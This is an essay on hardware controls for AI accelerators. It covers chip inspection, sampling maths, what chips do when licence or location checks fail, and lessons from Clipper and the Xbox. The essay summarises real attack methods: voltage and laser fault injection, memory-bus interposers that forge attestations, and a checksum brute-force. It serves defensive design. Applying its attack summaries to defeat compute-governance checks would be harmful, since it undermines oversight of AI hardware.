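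Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, published in January 2025, reports four successful entries and a fifth attack by Hextree, a security company Raspberry Pi had commissioned. All five required physical access. The table shows what each achieved and whether A4, the corrected stepping, fixed it.

| Type of attack | Result | Repair before A4 | Fixed in A4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage disturbance as the chip read its fuses | Debug access reopened | None | Yes |
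| Voltage disturbance during a reboot | Unsigned code ran | A fuse setting | Yes |
| Laser | Unsigned firmware passed the signature check | None | Yes |
| Electromagnetic pulses | Locked fuse memory became readable | Fuse settings that also prevent updates over USB | Yes |
| Ion-beam imaging | Stored bits became partly readable | Storing secrets in a different form | No |

A4 went on sale at the end of July 2025, about six and a half months after the company announced the results. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* explains that engineers corrected the circuits and the boot ROM by changing only the metal layers. They also made an intermediate stepping, A3, to test some of the fixes. The company withdrew its unsold A2 chips, the version on sale since launch, but it had already sold more than half a million boards with the RP2350.

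That was a manageable loss for a one-dollar chip. A vendor that had to withdraw 10,000 unsold accelerators at $30,000 each would be left with $300 million of stock, and a verifying state could no longer trust the ones already sold. These risks are a strong reason to finish the laboratory campaign before volume production.

The RP2350 is a cheap microcontroller and should be easier to break than a state's root of trust, but it was not an easy target. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), the winners' joint paper, stresses that their attacks succeeded despite dedicated countermeasures. One winner, Marius Muench, spent several months on the project and ran into many dead ends. Raspberry Pi concluded that it had overestimated the effectiveness of its disturbance detectors, the difficulty of causing several faults in one attack, and the cost of using a laser.

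If Raspberry Pi had closed the first challenge after a month, it could have announced that nobody had broken the chip. A second challenge, on its protected AES software, still had no winner after almost six months, so the organisers removed one of the defences, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*. Almost six months without a winner is better evidence of security than one month, but a public challenge reveals a successful attack only if the attacker reports it. A state that broke an accelerator's governance feature would have good reason to keep it secret, since the $20,000 prize is less than the price of one accelerator.

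### Forged server attestations

In 2025 researchers published three attacks on confidential computing in Intel and AMD servers. Each requires someone to attach cheap equipment to the server's memory. The equipment for Battering RAM cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where some of the researchers work. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives a range of $50 to $1,000 for Battering RAM and another attack, WireTap.

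The third attack, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), had the most serious consequences for attestation. Its equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of a comparable set-up at about $170,000. The attack extracted attestation keys from Intel servers whose status was fully up to date. With those keys, an attacker could sign false reports that verifiers would accept.

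They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running work without any protection. They could present a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer as their own, so they didn't need to steal a key from the GPU. Under a treaty, an owner might similarly use reports from an accelerator in an approved data centre to certify work running elsewhere. To prevent this, each report has to be tied to a particular machine and job by something the owner can't forge.

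AMD and Intel do not regard these attacks as failures of their products. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025) that it, too, considers them out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't fix the memory encryption in current processors with a microcode update.

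This position is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that such an attack requires physical access to the machine, so a guarded data centre offers real protection. Some services have therefore started to check that their servers are in a trusted company's building. But under a treaty, the state suspected of cheating may control the building, employ the guards and own the servers. It could give its engineers all the access they needed and use the building's security to keep inspectors out.

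Designers can avoid this weakness by keeping the device key, the last licence number and the meter inside the accelerator, and never relying on the host processor's attestation. The accelerator would still need protection from its owner. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors visit randomly chosen chips, install tamper-resistant cameras and require an explanation whenever a chip has been switched off. These measures would make tampering harder to hide, but a state in open breach of the treaty could remove the cameras.

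### Comparing chips with the agreed design

Laboratory attacks can show how well the samples resist tampering by an owner, but they may miss a deliberate change made at the factory. To look for one, inspectors can remove the silicon from the back of a chip and photograph its logic cells, the small standard circuits that engineers combine into larger ones. Software then compares the photographs with the layout file the vendor sent to the factory.

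Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested this method in 2023 on four chips made with progressively smaller features. According to Innovations Report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023), they couldn't alter finished chips, so Moos changed ten cells in each layout file and the others looked for mismatches between the files and the chips. The others found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were among the six replaced cells on the most advanced chip, made with a 28-nanometre process. The software also raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, some caused by dust.

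Photographing an area of one or two square millimetres on each chip took 23 to 53 hours. At the speed reached on the 28-nanometre chip, photographing an 800-square-millimetre accelerator would take one microscope about 3.4 years. The accelerator's cells would also be much smaller and would probably need more detailed images. Faster microscopes exist, but inspectors may still have to limit most of their work to the governance block. They could photograph a one-square-millimetre block in a day and a half, but would miss a change elsewhere that let the accelerator bypass the block.

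Inspectors also need to examine the wiring. Puschner and colleagues photographed only the lowest layer, which contains the cells. Raspberry Pi replaced the RP2350's boot ROM by changing the metal above that layer, so photographs of the lowest layer would probably look the same for the A2 and A4 versions of the chip. A factory could use the same method to install a boot ROM that accepted forged firmware. To find such a change, inspectors would have to strip and photograph the metal layers one at a time, which takes longer.

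Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the 2023 photographs with better software and found every change, including the three the first team had missed. But they also found pairs of cells that do different things and look practically identical from the back. In most of these pairs, one cell gives the opposite output to the other. The 28-nanometre chip had five such pairs, more than any of the older chips, and the researchers expect the problem to get worse as features shrink.

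To show why this matters, they designed a version of the Ibex processor, which OpenTitan also uses, with two cells swapped so that it would treat all software as fully privileged. They didn't manufacture it. Normal testing might well expose such a crude change, because the processor would allow things it should refuse. A back door activated only by a secret signal would be harder to find by testing but would require more swaps.

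Designers can avoid the confusing cells. Excluding all nine types from the 28-nanometre design increased its area by 0.013% and slowed it by 0.047%. A factory could still insert one of those cells, but the substitute would no longer look like the cell it replaced. The vendor has to make this choice before tape-out, and a team in a hurry could easily overlook it because it doesn't improve the chip's performance.

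This precaution covers only swapped cells. A factory might also change the chemical treatment of individual transistors, which ordinary photographs may not reveal, or add new circuits in the gaps between cells. Closing those gaps is difficult. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 designers tried to protect layouts for a 7-nanometre process against three attackers. Even highly optimised layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

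Inspectors could also measure each chip's power use during the same test, then photograph any chips with unusual readings. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) notes that such external methods need no access to the design, but are worse than imaging at locating an inserted circuit. In a chip with 80 billion transistors, the effect of two swapped cells would probably be too small to distinguish from the normal variation between chips.

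### How many chips to inspect

Imaging destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. If a share *p* of a large batch is tampered with and they choose *n* chips at random, their chance of picking at least one tampered chip is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1% of the chips have been tampered with, inspecting 298 gives slightly less than a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, and inspecting 299 gives slightly more. The table uses the earlier price of $30,000 per accelerator and assumes that inspection always detects tampering.

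| Share tampered with | Chips needed for 95% confidence | Value of the chips destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $870,000 |
| 1% | 299 | $9 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $90 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $899 million |

Which row applies depends on how many tampered chips would be dangerous. In a fleet of 4 million, even 1% would be enough for a large secret training programme. Aarne and Petrie suggest inspecting one finished device in 1,000. If 1,000 devices had been tampered with, this would give a 63% chance of sampling at least one. Raising that chance to 95% would require inspecting about three in 1,000, or 12,000 chips across the fleet.

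Whether inspectors can recognise a tampered chip matters more than how many chips they examine. If they had an independent 50% chance of recognising each tampered chip, they would need to examine 598 chips instead of 299. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because a factory would probably make the same change to every tampered chip. Inspectors who can't detect that change will miss it on every chip, however large the sample.

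A factory prints all the chips in a production run from the same masks, so a change to those masks would affect every chip, and a thorough inspection of one could reveal it. To tamper with only 1% of the chips, the factory would need separate masks for the altered layers and would have to track the wafers printed with them. Inspectors should therefore examine a few chips from different production lots as completely as they can, and check only the governance block on the rest. At 36 hours each, photographing the cells in 299 one-square-millimetre blocks would take ten microscopes about 45 days, plus time for preparation and wiring.

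Inspectors, not the vendor, must choose which chips to examine. They should pick serial numbers after the chips have reached their owners and collect those chips immediately, before anyone can substitute clean ones. They should treat a missing chip as a tampered one. Aarne and Petrie also propose distributing finished chips to customers at random, so that a state that had corrupted part of production couldn't be sure of receiving the altered chips.

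The vendor may object that complete photographs would give a rival much of the chip's layout, and a government that restricts exports of the chip would probably agree. The two states could keep the images in a shared laboratory, but both would have to trust its security. The guarantee processor in the flexHEG proposal avoids much of this problem. Its design is open source, so photographs of it would reveal no trade secrets. It is also simple enough that a factory might be able to make it with an older process, whose larger cells are easier to check. Inspectors would still have to examine the enclosure and confirm that all the accelerator's data passes through the processor, but they could do that without photographing the accelerator's circuits.

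## Choosing what the chip does when a check fails

Even a working chip will sometimes fail to renew its licence or prove its location. Its designers have to decide in advance what it does next, without knowing what will cause the failure.

When a location check fails, the chip can't determine why. Suppose an accelerator in Kuala Lumpur needs a new signed approval every day from a server in Singapore, which issues one after timing the chip's replies. If no valid approval arrives one day, the owner may have moved the chip to Shenzhen, or unplugged the network to hide the move. A ship's anchor may have cut a cable, so that the chip can't reach the server. Or the check itself may have broken, for instance because the server's certificate has expired and the chip rejects its messages.

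The verifier has a little more information, but often not enough to tell why a check failed. IAPS notes that a change in a chip's response time may mean that someone has moved it, or only that the data centre's connections have changed. It also counts a chip's failure to report as suspicious, which is sensible, although a cable fault could stop a whole region's chips from reporting. Even a correct location may not show who is using a chip or for what. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* points out that a GPU in Singapore could be running cloud services for a US company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. Someone usually has to investigate, and the chip's response to the failed check determines what the owner can do in the meantime.

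### Five possible responses

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | What a violator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Report only | An investigator's time | Everything, until someone finds the chip |
| Slow down | Large training runs stall | Small jobs |
| Stop after a grace period | Nothing, if someone repairs the fault in time | Everything, until the period ends |
| Stop at once | The current job, and all work until the repair | Almost nothing |
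| Disable permanently | A new chip | Nothing |

The Chip Security Act would start with reporting. According to the CAIS Action Fund, which defends the bill, companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The Georgetown researchers whose work Tavenner describes also treat a flagged chip as a lead to investigate, possibly with a physical inspection. They simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did.

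A chip could also slow down, as some Nvidia graphics cards once did when they detected cryptocurrency mining. IAPS mentions reducing interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which accelerators exchange data, until the owner explains what they are doing. This would severely slow a large training run, which needs thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, but a chip answering questions with a small model could work almost normally. The response is therefore fairly gentle on honest owners, but it would be less effective if developers found ways to train large models with less communication.

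Permanently disabling a chip is hard to justify without strong evidence of physical tampering. If the verifier let a certificate expire and this permanently disabled 10,000 accelerators, the owner would lose $300 million of hardware because of someone else's mistake.

### How often honest owners would lose a chip

Suppose a check wrongly fails once in a million times and each chip makes one check a day. A 90-day training run on 10,000 chips involves 900,000 checks. If the errors are independent and any failure stops the chip, the chance of at least one false lockout is

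1 − (1 − 0.000001)<sup>900,000</sup> ≈ 59%

One lockout would not ruin the run, because developers already save their progress regularly and keep spare chips to deal with ordinary failures. If they saved every hour, they would lose an average of half an hour of work per lockout, or 5,000 chip-hours, plus the time to restart.

To reduce the risk to 1% by making the check more reliable, engineers would need a false-failure rate of about one in 90 million. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take about 270 million checks without a false failure, so the 1,000-chip cluster test described earlier would have to run for 15 months.

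Requiring two failures on successive days before the chip stops is much cheaper. If errors are independent, the chance of a false lockout during the run falls to less than one in a million, but a violator gets an extra day.

But some failures come from a defect that stays until someone repairs it, so every later check fails too. If one failure in a thousand is of this kind, the chance of a false lockout can't fall below about 0.09%, however many failures the chip requires before it locks.

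Faults that affect every chip at once are a bigger problem than errors on individual chips. If there is a 1% chance each year that an expired certificate or a software bug makes all the checks fail, the chance during a 90-day run is about 0.25%. Such a fault would lock all 10,000 chips, so it adds 25 lockouts to the expected total, compared with 0.9 from independent errors if a single failed check is enough to lock a chip.

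### Expired certificates at Google and Microsoft

On 9 March 2025, second-generation Chromecasts, which play video from a phone on a television, stopped working, as did the Chromecast Audio. Bitdefender's *Chromecast chaos* links the "untrusted device" errors to an intermediate certificate, which connects a device's own certificate to one that other software already trusts. The intermediate certificate was valid for ten years, and apparently nobody at Google had renewed it. The devices were genuine, and retrying could not clear the error.

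Some owners tried a factory reset, and Google then warned this could make recovery harder. A researcher quoted in Slashdot's *As Chromecast outage drags on, fix could be days to weeks away* said Google could not fix the problem from its servers and would have to update its phone apps or replace the certificates. Posts in the Google Nest Community (2025) forum show owners still waiting on 13 March. Google then released an update over several days, and CyberInsider's *Google rolls out fix for bricked Chromecast devices but there's a catch* explains that devices had to stay online to receive it. There seems to be no reliable public count of the devices affected.

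Microsoft's 2011 Secure Boot certificates, which tell PCs whose boot software to trust, show the effects of a fail-open design. They expired between 24 June and 19 October 2026, according to Digital Citizen's *Windows Secure Boot certificate updates are still rolling out*. In October, *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (Maldonado, 2026) reported that PCs without the replacement certificates were still starting. In *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), Microsoft had told customers to expect this. Those PCs still install ordinary Windows updates, but they can't receive new protections for the early stages of booting, so they gradually become less secure.

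The replacement certificates caused more immediate trouble than the expiry. Microsoft (2025) had warned that a few PCs might not start after receiving them, or might ask for a BitLocker recovery key. BitLocker encrypts the disk and unlocks it automatically only if measurements of the boot process match earlier ones. Because it fails closed, a legitimate change can keep the disk locked until someone enters the recovery key, just as tampering can.

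Windows Latest's *Microsoft and OEMs couldn't fix all Secure Boot errors* (2026) describes an administrator of more than 7,000 HP laptops who forced the new certificates onto test machines and repeatedly triggered BitLocker recovery. Going back to older firmware stopped the recoveries. Another administrator had about 700 HP laptops that could not finish the update. One user said that some older HP models lacked the memory to store the new certificates. In July, WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026) reported that Microsoft had paused the rollout on certain PCs because firmware problems could prevent them from starting.

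An accelerator could fail if one check accepted an expired certificate but another rejected the new certificate as an attack. Engineers therefore need to test certificate renewal as well as expiry on every supported combination of hardware and firmware.

Another set of Microsoft certificates, which PCs use to recognise the Windows Update servers, will expire in May and June 2027. Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* explains that PCs without the new certificates will lose access to those servers. Owners of those PCs will then have to get the missing update another way, for example by downloading it from Microsoft's catalogue. An accelerator would need a similar way out of a lockout. It could accept a signed release message that an engineer brings on a USB drive, as long as the chip checks the message with a spare key that doesn't depend on the expired certificate.

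### The disputed locks in Polish trains

In Poland, the train manufacturer Newag and a group of hackers disagree about why some trains stopped working. Railway Technology reports that the dispute involves 11 trains. In 2022 the rail operator in Lower Silesia reported that four of its Impuls trains would not start. It had sent them to an independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), instead of to Newag.

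A group called Dragon Sector examined the trains' software. According to 404 Media's *Polish hackers repaired trains the manufacturer artificially bricked*, it contained code that stopped the trains from running if GPS showed that they had spent a certain number of days at an independent repair centre. Notes from Poland reports that Newag, the manufacturer, called the findings wrong and blamed the problems on interventions by third parties.

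Newag also sued SPS and members of Dragon Sector for copyright infringement, seeking almost six million złoty (about €1.4 million). The case began on 28 August 2024. Woźniak's *Newag admits* reports that the company accepts the hackers did not modify the trains' software. Railway News' *Hacked Polish Trains* (2025), updated in May 2026, still describes a legal dispute.

If Dragon Sector is right, the code stopped trains because of ordinary repairs. Even if Newag is right, the operator had trains that would not start and no agreed way to find out why. To avoid this, the designers of a governance feature should publish every condition that can stop a chip, and the chip should keep a signed record of the reason for each refusal. Both the owner and the verifier should be able to read that record even when the chip is locked.

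### What a grace period gives away

Both certificate problems took more than a day to repair. A grace period would give honest owners time to fix such faults, but it would also let a violator keep computing. The table shows how much work 10,000 chips could do before stopping, compared with the 90-day run above. The last column assumes larger clusters lose no efficiency.

| Grace period | Work done, in chip-days | Share of the 90-day run | Chips needed to finish the whole run in time |
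|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10,000 | 1% | 900,000 |
| 7 days | 70,000 | 8% | 129,000 |
| 30 days | 300,000 | 33% | 30,000 |
| 90 days | 900,000 | 100% | 10,000 |

Seven days might have been just too short for the Chromecast outage. Thirty days would probably have been enough, but a violator with 30,000 chips could complete the run in that time. The right length therefore depends on how many chips a violator could gather and how quickly the verifier can repair its faults.

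An owner might also use the grace period repeatedly. If every successful check restored all 30 days, the owner of a licensed cluster could disconnect it for 29 days, reconnect it for a few minutes and disconnect it again. The chip should instead have a fixed allowance, perhaps 30 days a year, that only the verifier can restore, and only after finding the cause of a failure.

The chip has to measure the allowance with its own counter because the owner controls the date on the host computer. The counter stops when the chip has no power, but the chip can't do any work then either. The counter also has to keep its value through restarts, so it needs the same power-cut tests as the licence meter.

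### Why a chip might have to stop

The main argument for failing closed is that an owner can otherwise defeat the check by blocking it. A smuggler could disconnect a fail-open accelerator from the internet and train models with it indefinitely. A report that the chip had stopped responding would help American investigators if the chip was in a country that allowed inspections, but much less if it was already in a Chinese data centre.

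Some proposals would make the chip itself enforce the result of a location check. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* mentions a US lawmaker's 2025 proposal to combine location checks with restrictions on booting. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip-technology company Rambus suggests that a chip could measure its distance from trusted servers each time it boots. The chip would have to authenticate the servers' replies, because the operator of a private data centre could otherwise set up fake servers near it.

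A check at boot never interrupts a running job, but an owner can avoid it for months by not restarting the chip. It also means that after a power cut, every accelerator in the data centre needs an answer from the servers at once, possibly while the network is still down.

### Why stopping is dangerous

*No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which Nvidia published in August 2025, argued against any kind of kill switch. Nvidia said a built-in way to disable GPUs would be a single point of failure and a gift to hackers. It compared the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It also noted that its GPUs are already used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, among other things.

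The safety argument is strong for those products but weaker for the accelerators that governance proposals usually cover. A law could exempt the GPU in a hospital scanner without weakening controls on large training clusters. The exemption is harder to define if the hospital sends its scans to a cloud service, because that service may use the same accelerators that other customers use for training.

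Nvidia's point about single failures also applies to features that wouldn't normally be called kill switches. An offline licence needs no remote command, but whoever issues the licences can stop the chips by refusing to renew them. If the chips need regular approval over a network, a saboteur could stop them all by keeping the approval server offline for longer than the grace period, without stealing a key or finding a bug.

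Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, says in Semiconductor Engineering's article that verifying a chip's location adds little for attackers to exploit, but a remote shutdown function could create new vulnerabilities. The body in charge might use it unilaterally. Requiring several parties to agree would reduce that risk, but outsiders might still find a way to trigger a shutdown.

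Buyers may also refuse chips that a foreign government could stop. Nvidia published its post soon after a Chinese regulator summoned the company over alleged backdoors, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether the measures in the Chip Security Act would preserve global trust in US technology, although the bill mainly covers locating chips and reporting diversion.

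Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, and its post focuses on controls that work without the user's knowledge or consent. The argument applies less directly to a buyer who has read the design and agreed to its conditions. But consent doesn't protect that buyer from a faulty check, a stolen key or a government that later breaks the agreement.

### Compromises between stopping and carrying on

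A chip can stop at once when it receives clear evidence of a violation, but it must also restrict its use eventually if it loses contact. Otherwise, a violator would block the connection before any evidence could reach the chip. This restriction can take effect slowly and leave the chip partly usable.

One reasonable design would let a chip run normally for seven days without approval, then reduce its interconnect bandwidth, and stop it after another 30 days. Small jobs could continue for more than five weeks, but a large training run would lose the use of its cluster after one week. For a treaty, the states could omit the final stop and let the chip run small jobs permanently, much like the approved baseline in the flexHEG proposal. A saboteur could then slow the owner's data centres but not shut them down.

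Using several approval servers would reduce false alarms. If three servers were each unavailable 1% of the time, independently of one another, all three would be unavailable at once only one millionth of the time. Accepting an approval from any of them wouldn't make a timed location check less strict, since each server would still have to show that the chip was close enough. But the servers should use different software, network providers and certificate expiry dates, or one fault could disable all three. The state that owns the chips might reasonably ask for one of the servers to be in a neutral country.

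The issuer could also supply several months of offline licences in advance. This protects an honest owner from network failures and sudden political decisions, but a violator can use the remaining licences too. The states would have to count these months in the grace period when they decide how much computing they are willing to risk.

### From observing to enforcing

Even with these precautions, nobody will know the false-alarm rate in real data centres until the check has run there. The verifier should therefore introduce the consequences in four stages: observe, warn, limit and enforce.

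Microsoft's certificate rollout is a useful precedent. Microsoft groups PCs with similar hardware and firmware, then updates the groups where earlier updates succeeded (Microsoft, 2026). It pauses groups with known problems and may delay others until it has more data. Most of that data comes from ordinary PCs, so Microsoft advises extra testing for servers. An accelerator programme should likewise treat each stepping and firmware version separately, because success with one is weak evidence that another will work.

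The table assumes 100,000 accelerators that each make one check a day. The thresholds are suggestions, and the times assume no false alarms.

| Stage | When a check fails | Needed before the next stage | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | The chip records the failure and carries on | Fewer than one false alarm in 100,000 checks | Three months, to include restarts and firmware updates |
| Warn | The owner and verifier receive a warning and look for the cause | Fewer than one false alarm in a million checks, and a repair within seven days for 99% of faults | 30 days |
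| Limit | The chip reduces its interconnect bandwidth after seven days | Fewer than one wrongful limit in 10 million checks | 300 days |
| Enforce | The chip stops after another 30 days | The same rate, for as long as the chips are in use | No end date |

The first three stages take about 14 months. A single false alarm during the warning stage would raise the number of checks needed from 3 million to about 4.7 million and extend the testing from 30 days to 47. At the final threshold, a 90-day run on 10,000 chips would still have up to a 9% chance of at least one wrongful limit.

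With a million accelerators, the 300 days would shrink to 30, which might appeal to a regulator facing a deadline. But those 30 days would not include a yearly network upgrade or a certificate that expires in the tenth month. Engineers can rehearse some of these events on a test cluster. They should move the date past every certificate's expiry, disconnect the approval servers for longer than the grace period, restart all the chips at once, and practice releasing a locked cluster. These rehearsals are short compared with 300 days, so there's little reason to skip them.

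Measuring false alarms also requires chips that are known to comply. Owners who dislike the feature could interrupt their own networks and report the failures as false alarms, which would keep the programme in its early stages. The verifier should therefore calculate the false-alarm rate from randomly chosen chips in data centres that inspectors can visit. It should also move a few test chips and block others' connections to confirm that the check detects both.

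If a firmware update pushes the false-alarm rate above the threshold, the verifier should return the chips running it to the warning stage until engineers find the cause. The vendor should not be able to order that return alone, because it could then easily switch off enforcement for a favoured customer.

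## What happened to earlier hardware controls built in a hurry

Most of these tests and reviews take weeks or months, so a vendor with a deadline will want to cut some of them. Doing so would presumably cause security flaws, but this is hard to test because vendors rarely publish their schedules. Accounts of the pressure on designers do exist for two older hardware controls: the Clipper chip, which the US government announced in 1993, and the security system of Microsoft's original Xbox, released in 2001.

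### The Clipper chip

In 1992 the telephone company AT&T announced a device that encrypted phone calls. The government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), by Matt Blaze, an AT&T researcher at the time of these events, the National Security Agency (NSA) "hurriedly" designed a new encryption system that police could decrypt. AT&T recalled its original device and built the new chip, called Clipper, into a replacement. In return, the government agreed to buy a significant number of the replacement devices.

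Clipper was supposed to give the public strong encryption while letting police with legal authority listen in. It encrypted each call with an 80-bit key, using a secret NSA cipher called Skipjack. Before two chips could talk, they also had to exchange a 128-bit access field, which contained:

- the key for that call, encrypted with another key unique to the sender's chip (80 bits)
- the chip's serial number (32 bits)
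- a checksum (16 bits)

Two agencies each held half of every chip's unique key. Police who had recorded a call could read the chip's serial number from the access field, ask the agencies for both halves and use them to recover the key for that call. To stop users from leaving the field out, the receiving chip was designed not to decrypt anything until it had received a valid one. But the receiving chip didn't have the sender's unique key, so it could only test the field's checksum and couldn't verify that the encrypted call key was genuine.

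The President had promised to let outside experts examine the secret cipher. Eleven were invited and five accepted, including an AT&T employee who was working on the phone. They first met on 21 June 1993 and published their findings 37 days later. In the *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (1993), Brickell, Denning and colleagues acknowledged that a full evaluation would take many person-years, so they mainly examined how the NSA had tested the cipher and added some tests of their own. They found the cipher sound. Its key was 24 bits longer than that of DES, the standard cipher at the time. If computing costs halved every 18 months, it would be 36 years before trying every Skipjack key cost as little as trying every DES key did in 1993.

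NSA staff also briefed the reviewers on the access field, but the reviewers put off judging the wider system until a later report because parts of it were still being designed.

Blaze looked at the part they had postponed. The NSA lent him prototypes of Tessera, a plug-in card that used a related chip to encrypt email and other data. He found that the card rejected an access field if he changed any single bit, but that a random field had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A sender could therefore have the card test random fields until it accepted one, which took about 28 minutes. The receiver's chip would then decrypt the message normally, but police would recover a useless key. Blaze wrote up the result in April 1994, a year after the government announced Clipper, and *The New York Times* put it on the front page.

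Officials replied that they had already known about the weakness. In a response that Ferguson (1994) reposted in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*, NIST explained that equipment makers had opposed any checksum because a transmission error in it could block a call. They eventually accepted one, provided the whole field stayed within 128 bits. The designers had also lengthened the serial number from 25 bits to 32 to make room for several manufacturers, which left 16 bits for the checksum. NIST argued that nobody would wait 28 minutes to start a phone call, and that anyone avoiding wiretaps would simply use other encryption. AT&T added that people could get at the access field on the card but not on the phone, according to an article kept by the digital-rights group EFF.

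The reply is fairly convincing for phone calls, but much less so for email, where a half-hour delay hardly matters. NIST said that the NSA had already added safeguards to the production cards. If the seven bits given to the serial number had gone to the checksum instead, making it 23 bits long, the same search would have taken two and a half days. With a 32-bit checksum, it would have taken three and a half years.

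The designers probably didn't need more time to notice the problem, since anyone who knew the checksum's length could work out in a minute how many tries it would take to defeat it. But a longer outside review could have forced officials to defend the choice before AT&T built a product around it. An accelerator's designers would have even less excuse for such a short check, because the chip's owner has time to keep guessing. At 100 attempts a second, trying every value of a 16-bit check on a licence would take about 11 minutes.

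The initial design of Skipjack, Clipper's cipher, dated from 1987, and dozens of NSA evaluators had tried to break it, many for at least a year. When the government published the cipher in 1998, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues spent a week on it, and their main result, in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts* (1998), broke only a modified version. The old, heavily tested cipher therefore held up better than Clipper's newer access field. This is reasonable evidence that time helps, although the access field, unlike the cipher, also had to satisfy police, chipmakers and telephone engineers.

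Clipper failed commercially as well. Only AT&T made a full product with it. Blaze thinks it would have failed even with a stronger checksum, because people distrusted a government database of keys and software could encrypt calls almost for free.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

In 2021 Nvidia began selling graphics cards that slowed down when they detected cryptocurrency mining. The limit was meant to leave more cards for gamers, but Nvidia then released an official driver that removed it by mistake. Miners found other ways around the limit in 2021 and 2022.

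Nvidia had a reason to hurry because gamers were short of cards, but that doesn't show that haste caused the mistake. More development time might not have prevented it, because the fault was in a later software release. Running a mining program on the finished driver for a few minutes would have exposed it.

The later bypasses are less easily explained by a missing test. Miners had the cards at home, would earn more every day if they succeeded, and could keep changing their software until the card no longer detected mining. More testing by Nvidia might have slowed them down, but when a feature has to recognise forbidden work, some owners will always disguise it.

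### The first Xbox

Microsoft sold the first Xbox, launched in late 2001, at a subsidised price and wanted it to run only licensed games. *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* (Steil, 2005) explains that the company built the console from ordinary PC parts because it had very little time. A hidden 512-byte boot ROM in one of the support chips had to check the next piece of code before running it.

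Two late changes defeated that check. First, the engineers replaced the cipher it relied on. The ROM checked only the last four bytes, which would have been enough with the old cipher because changing one byte would have scrambled everything after it. With the new cipher, a changed byte affected nothing else, so the ROM accepted altered code. Second, Microsoft switched from AMD to Intel processors after developers already had AMD-based machines. The ROM was supposed to halt the console after a failed check, but its method worked only on AMD processors. An Intel processor kept running and could execute an attacker's code.

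Andrew Huang, a doctoral student at MIT, extracted the Xbox's secret ROM by recording data as it travelled between chips, which Microsoft's developers had thought nobody could do. The Xbox was the first of the three main consoles of its generation to be broken, though Steil doesn't say how long after launch Huang extracted the ROM.

Microsoft then hurried the repair. It scrapped thousands of finished support chips and made new ones with an extra check, but the check used a cipher in a way that a standard textbook warned against. Hackers extracted the new ROM within two weeks after the revised console appeared. The Intel fault was also still there. Hackers discovered it only weeks after the first repair, so a slightly later repair could have fixed both faults. Microsoft decided that scrapping the chips a second time would cost too much.

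A little more time would probably have helped. The engineers could have altered one byte and seen whether the console still started, or made the check fail on an Intel machine and seen whether the machine stopped. Each test would have taken minutes. Steil suspects that very few people at Microsoft had seen the security code, so an outside reviewer might have caught the mistakes too.

Steil belonged to the group that attacked the console, and he inferred some of these explanations from the console's finished code. Cost also explains some of the weaknesses. Putting the secret ROM inside the main processor would have kept its contents off the connections between chips, but Microsoft could not then have used cheap standard processors.

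### The Xbox One's 12 years

Microsoft's Xbox One, launched in 2013, also had a launch date to meet, but its security lasted much longer. Microsoft's *Tony Chen*, a short biography of one of the designers, says he started working on Xbox security in 2011, about two years before the launch. The company may have begun earlier, but the programme doesn't look unusually slow.

The Xbox One's designers had learned from the earlier consoles. *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019) describes a custom chip, built with AMD, that treats everything it reads from the disk, flash storage and even main memory as untrusted. The designers also made most of the software replaceable. Breaking one version didn't let an attacker decrypt or run later ones, according to the abstract of RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026).

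Only the boot ROM had to be right the first time, and the designers kept it small, at about 19 kilobytes of code according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*. They also closed the debug ports, added random delays to make precisely timed attacks harder, and confined parts of the boot code to separate areas of memory so that one error would not give an attacker control of everything.

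In March 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented a way to break the boot ROM through a flaw that Microsoft can't patch. The attack briefly disturbs the supply voltage twice during start-up. The first disturbance stops the chip from switching on its memory protection, and the second makes it run the attacker's code. Each works about once in 100 tries, so both work in the same attempt about once in 10,000. Finding the right settings took millions of restarts.

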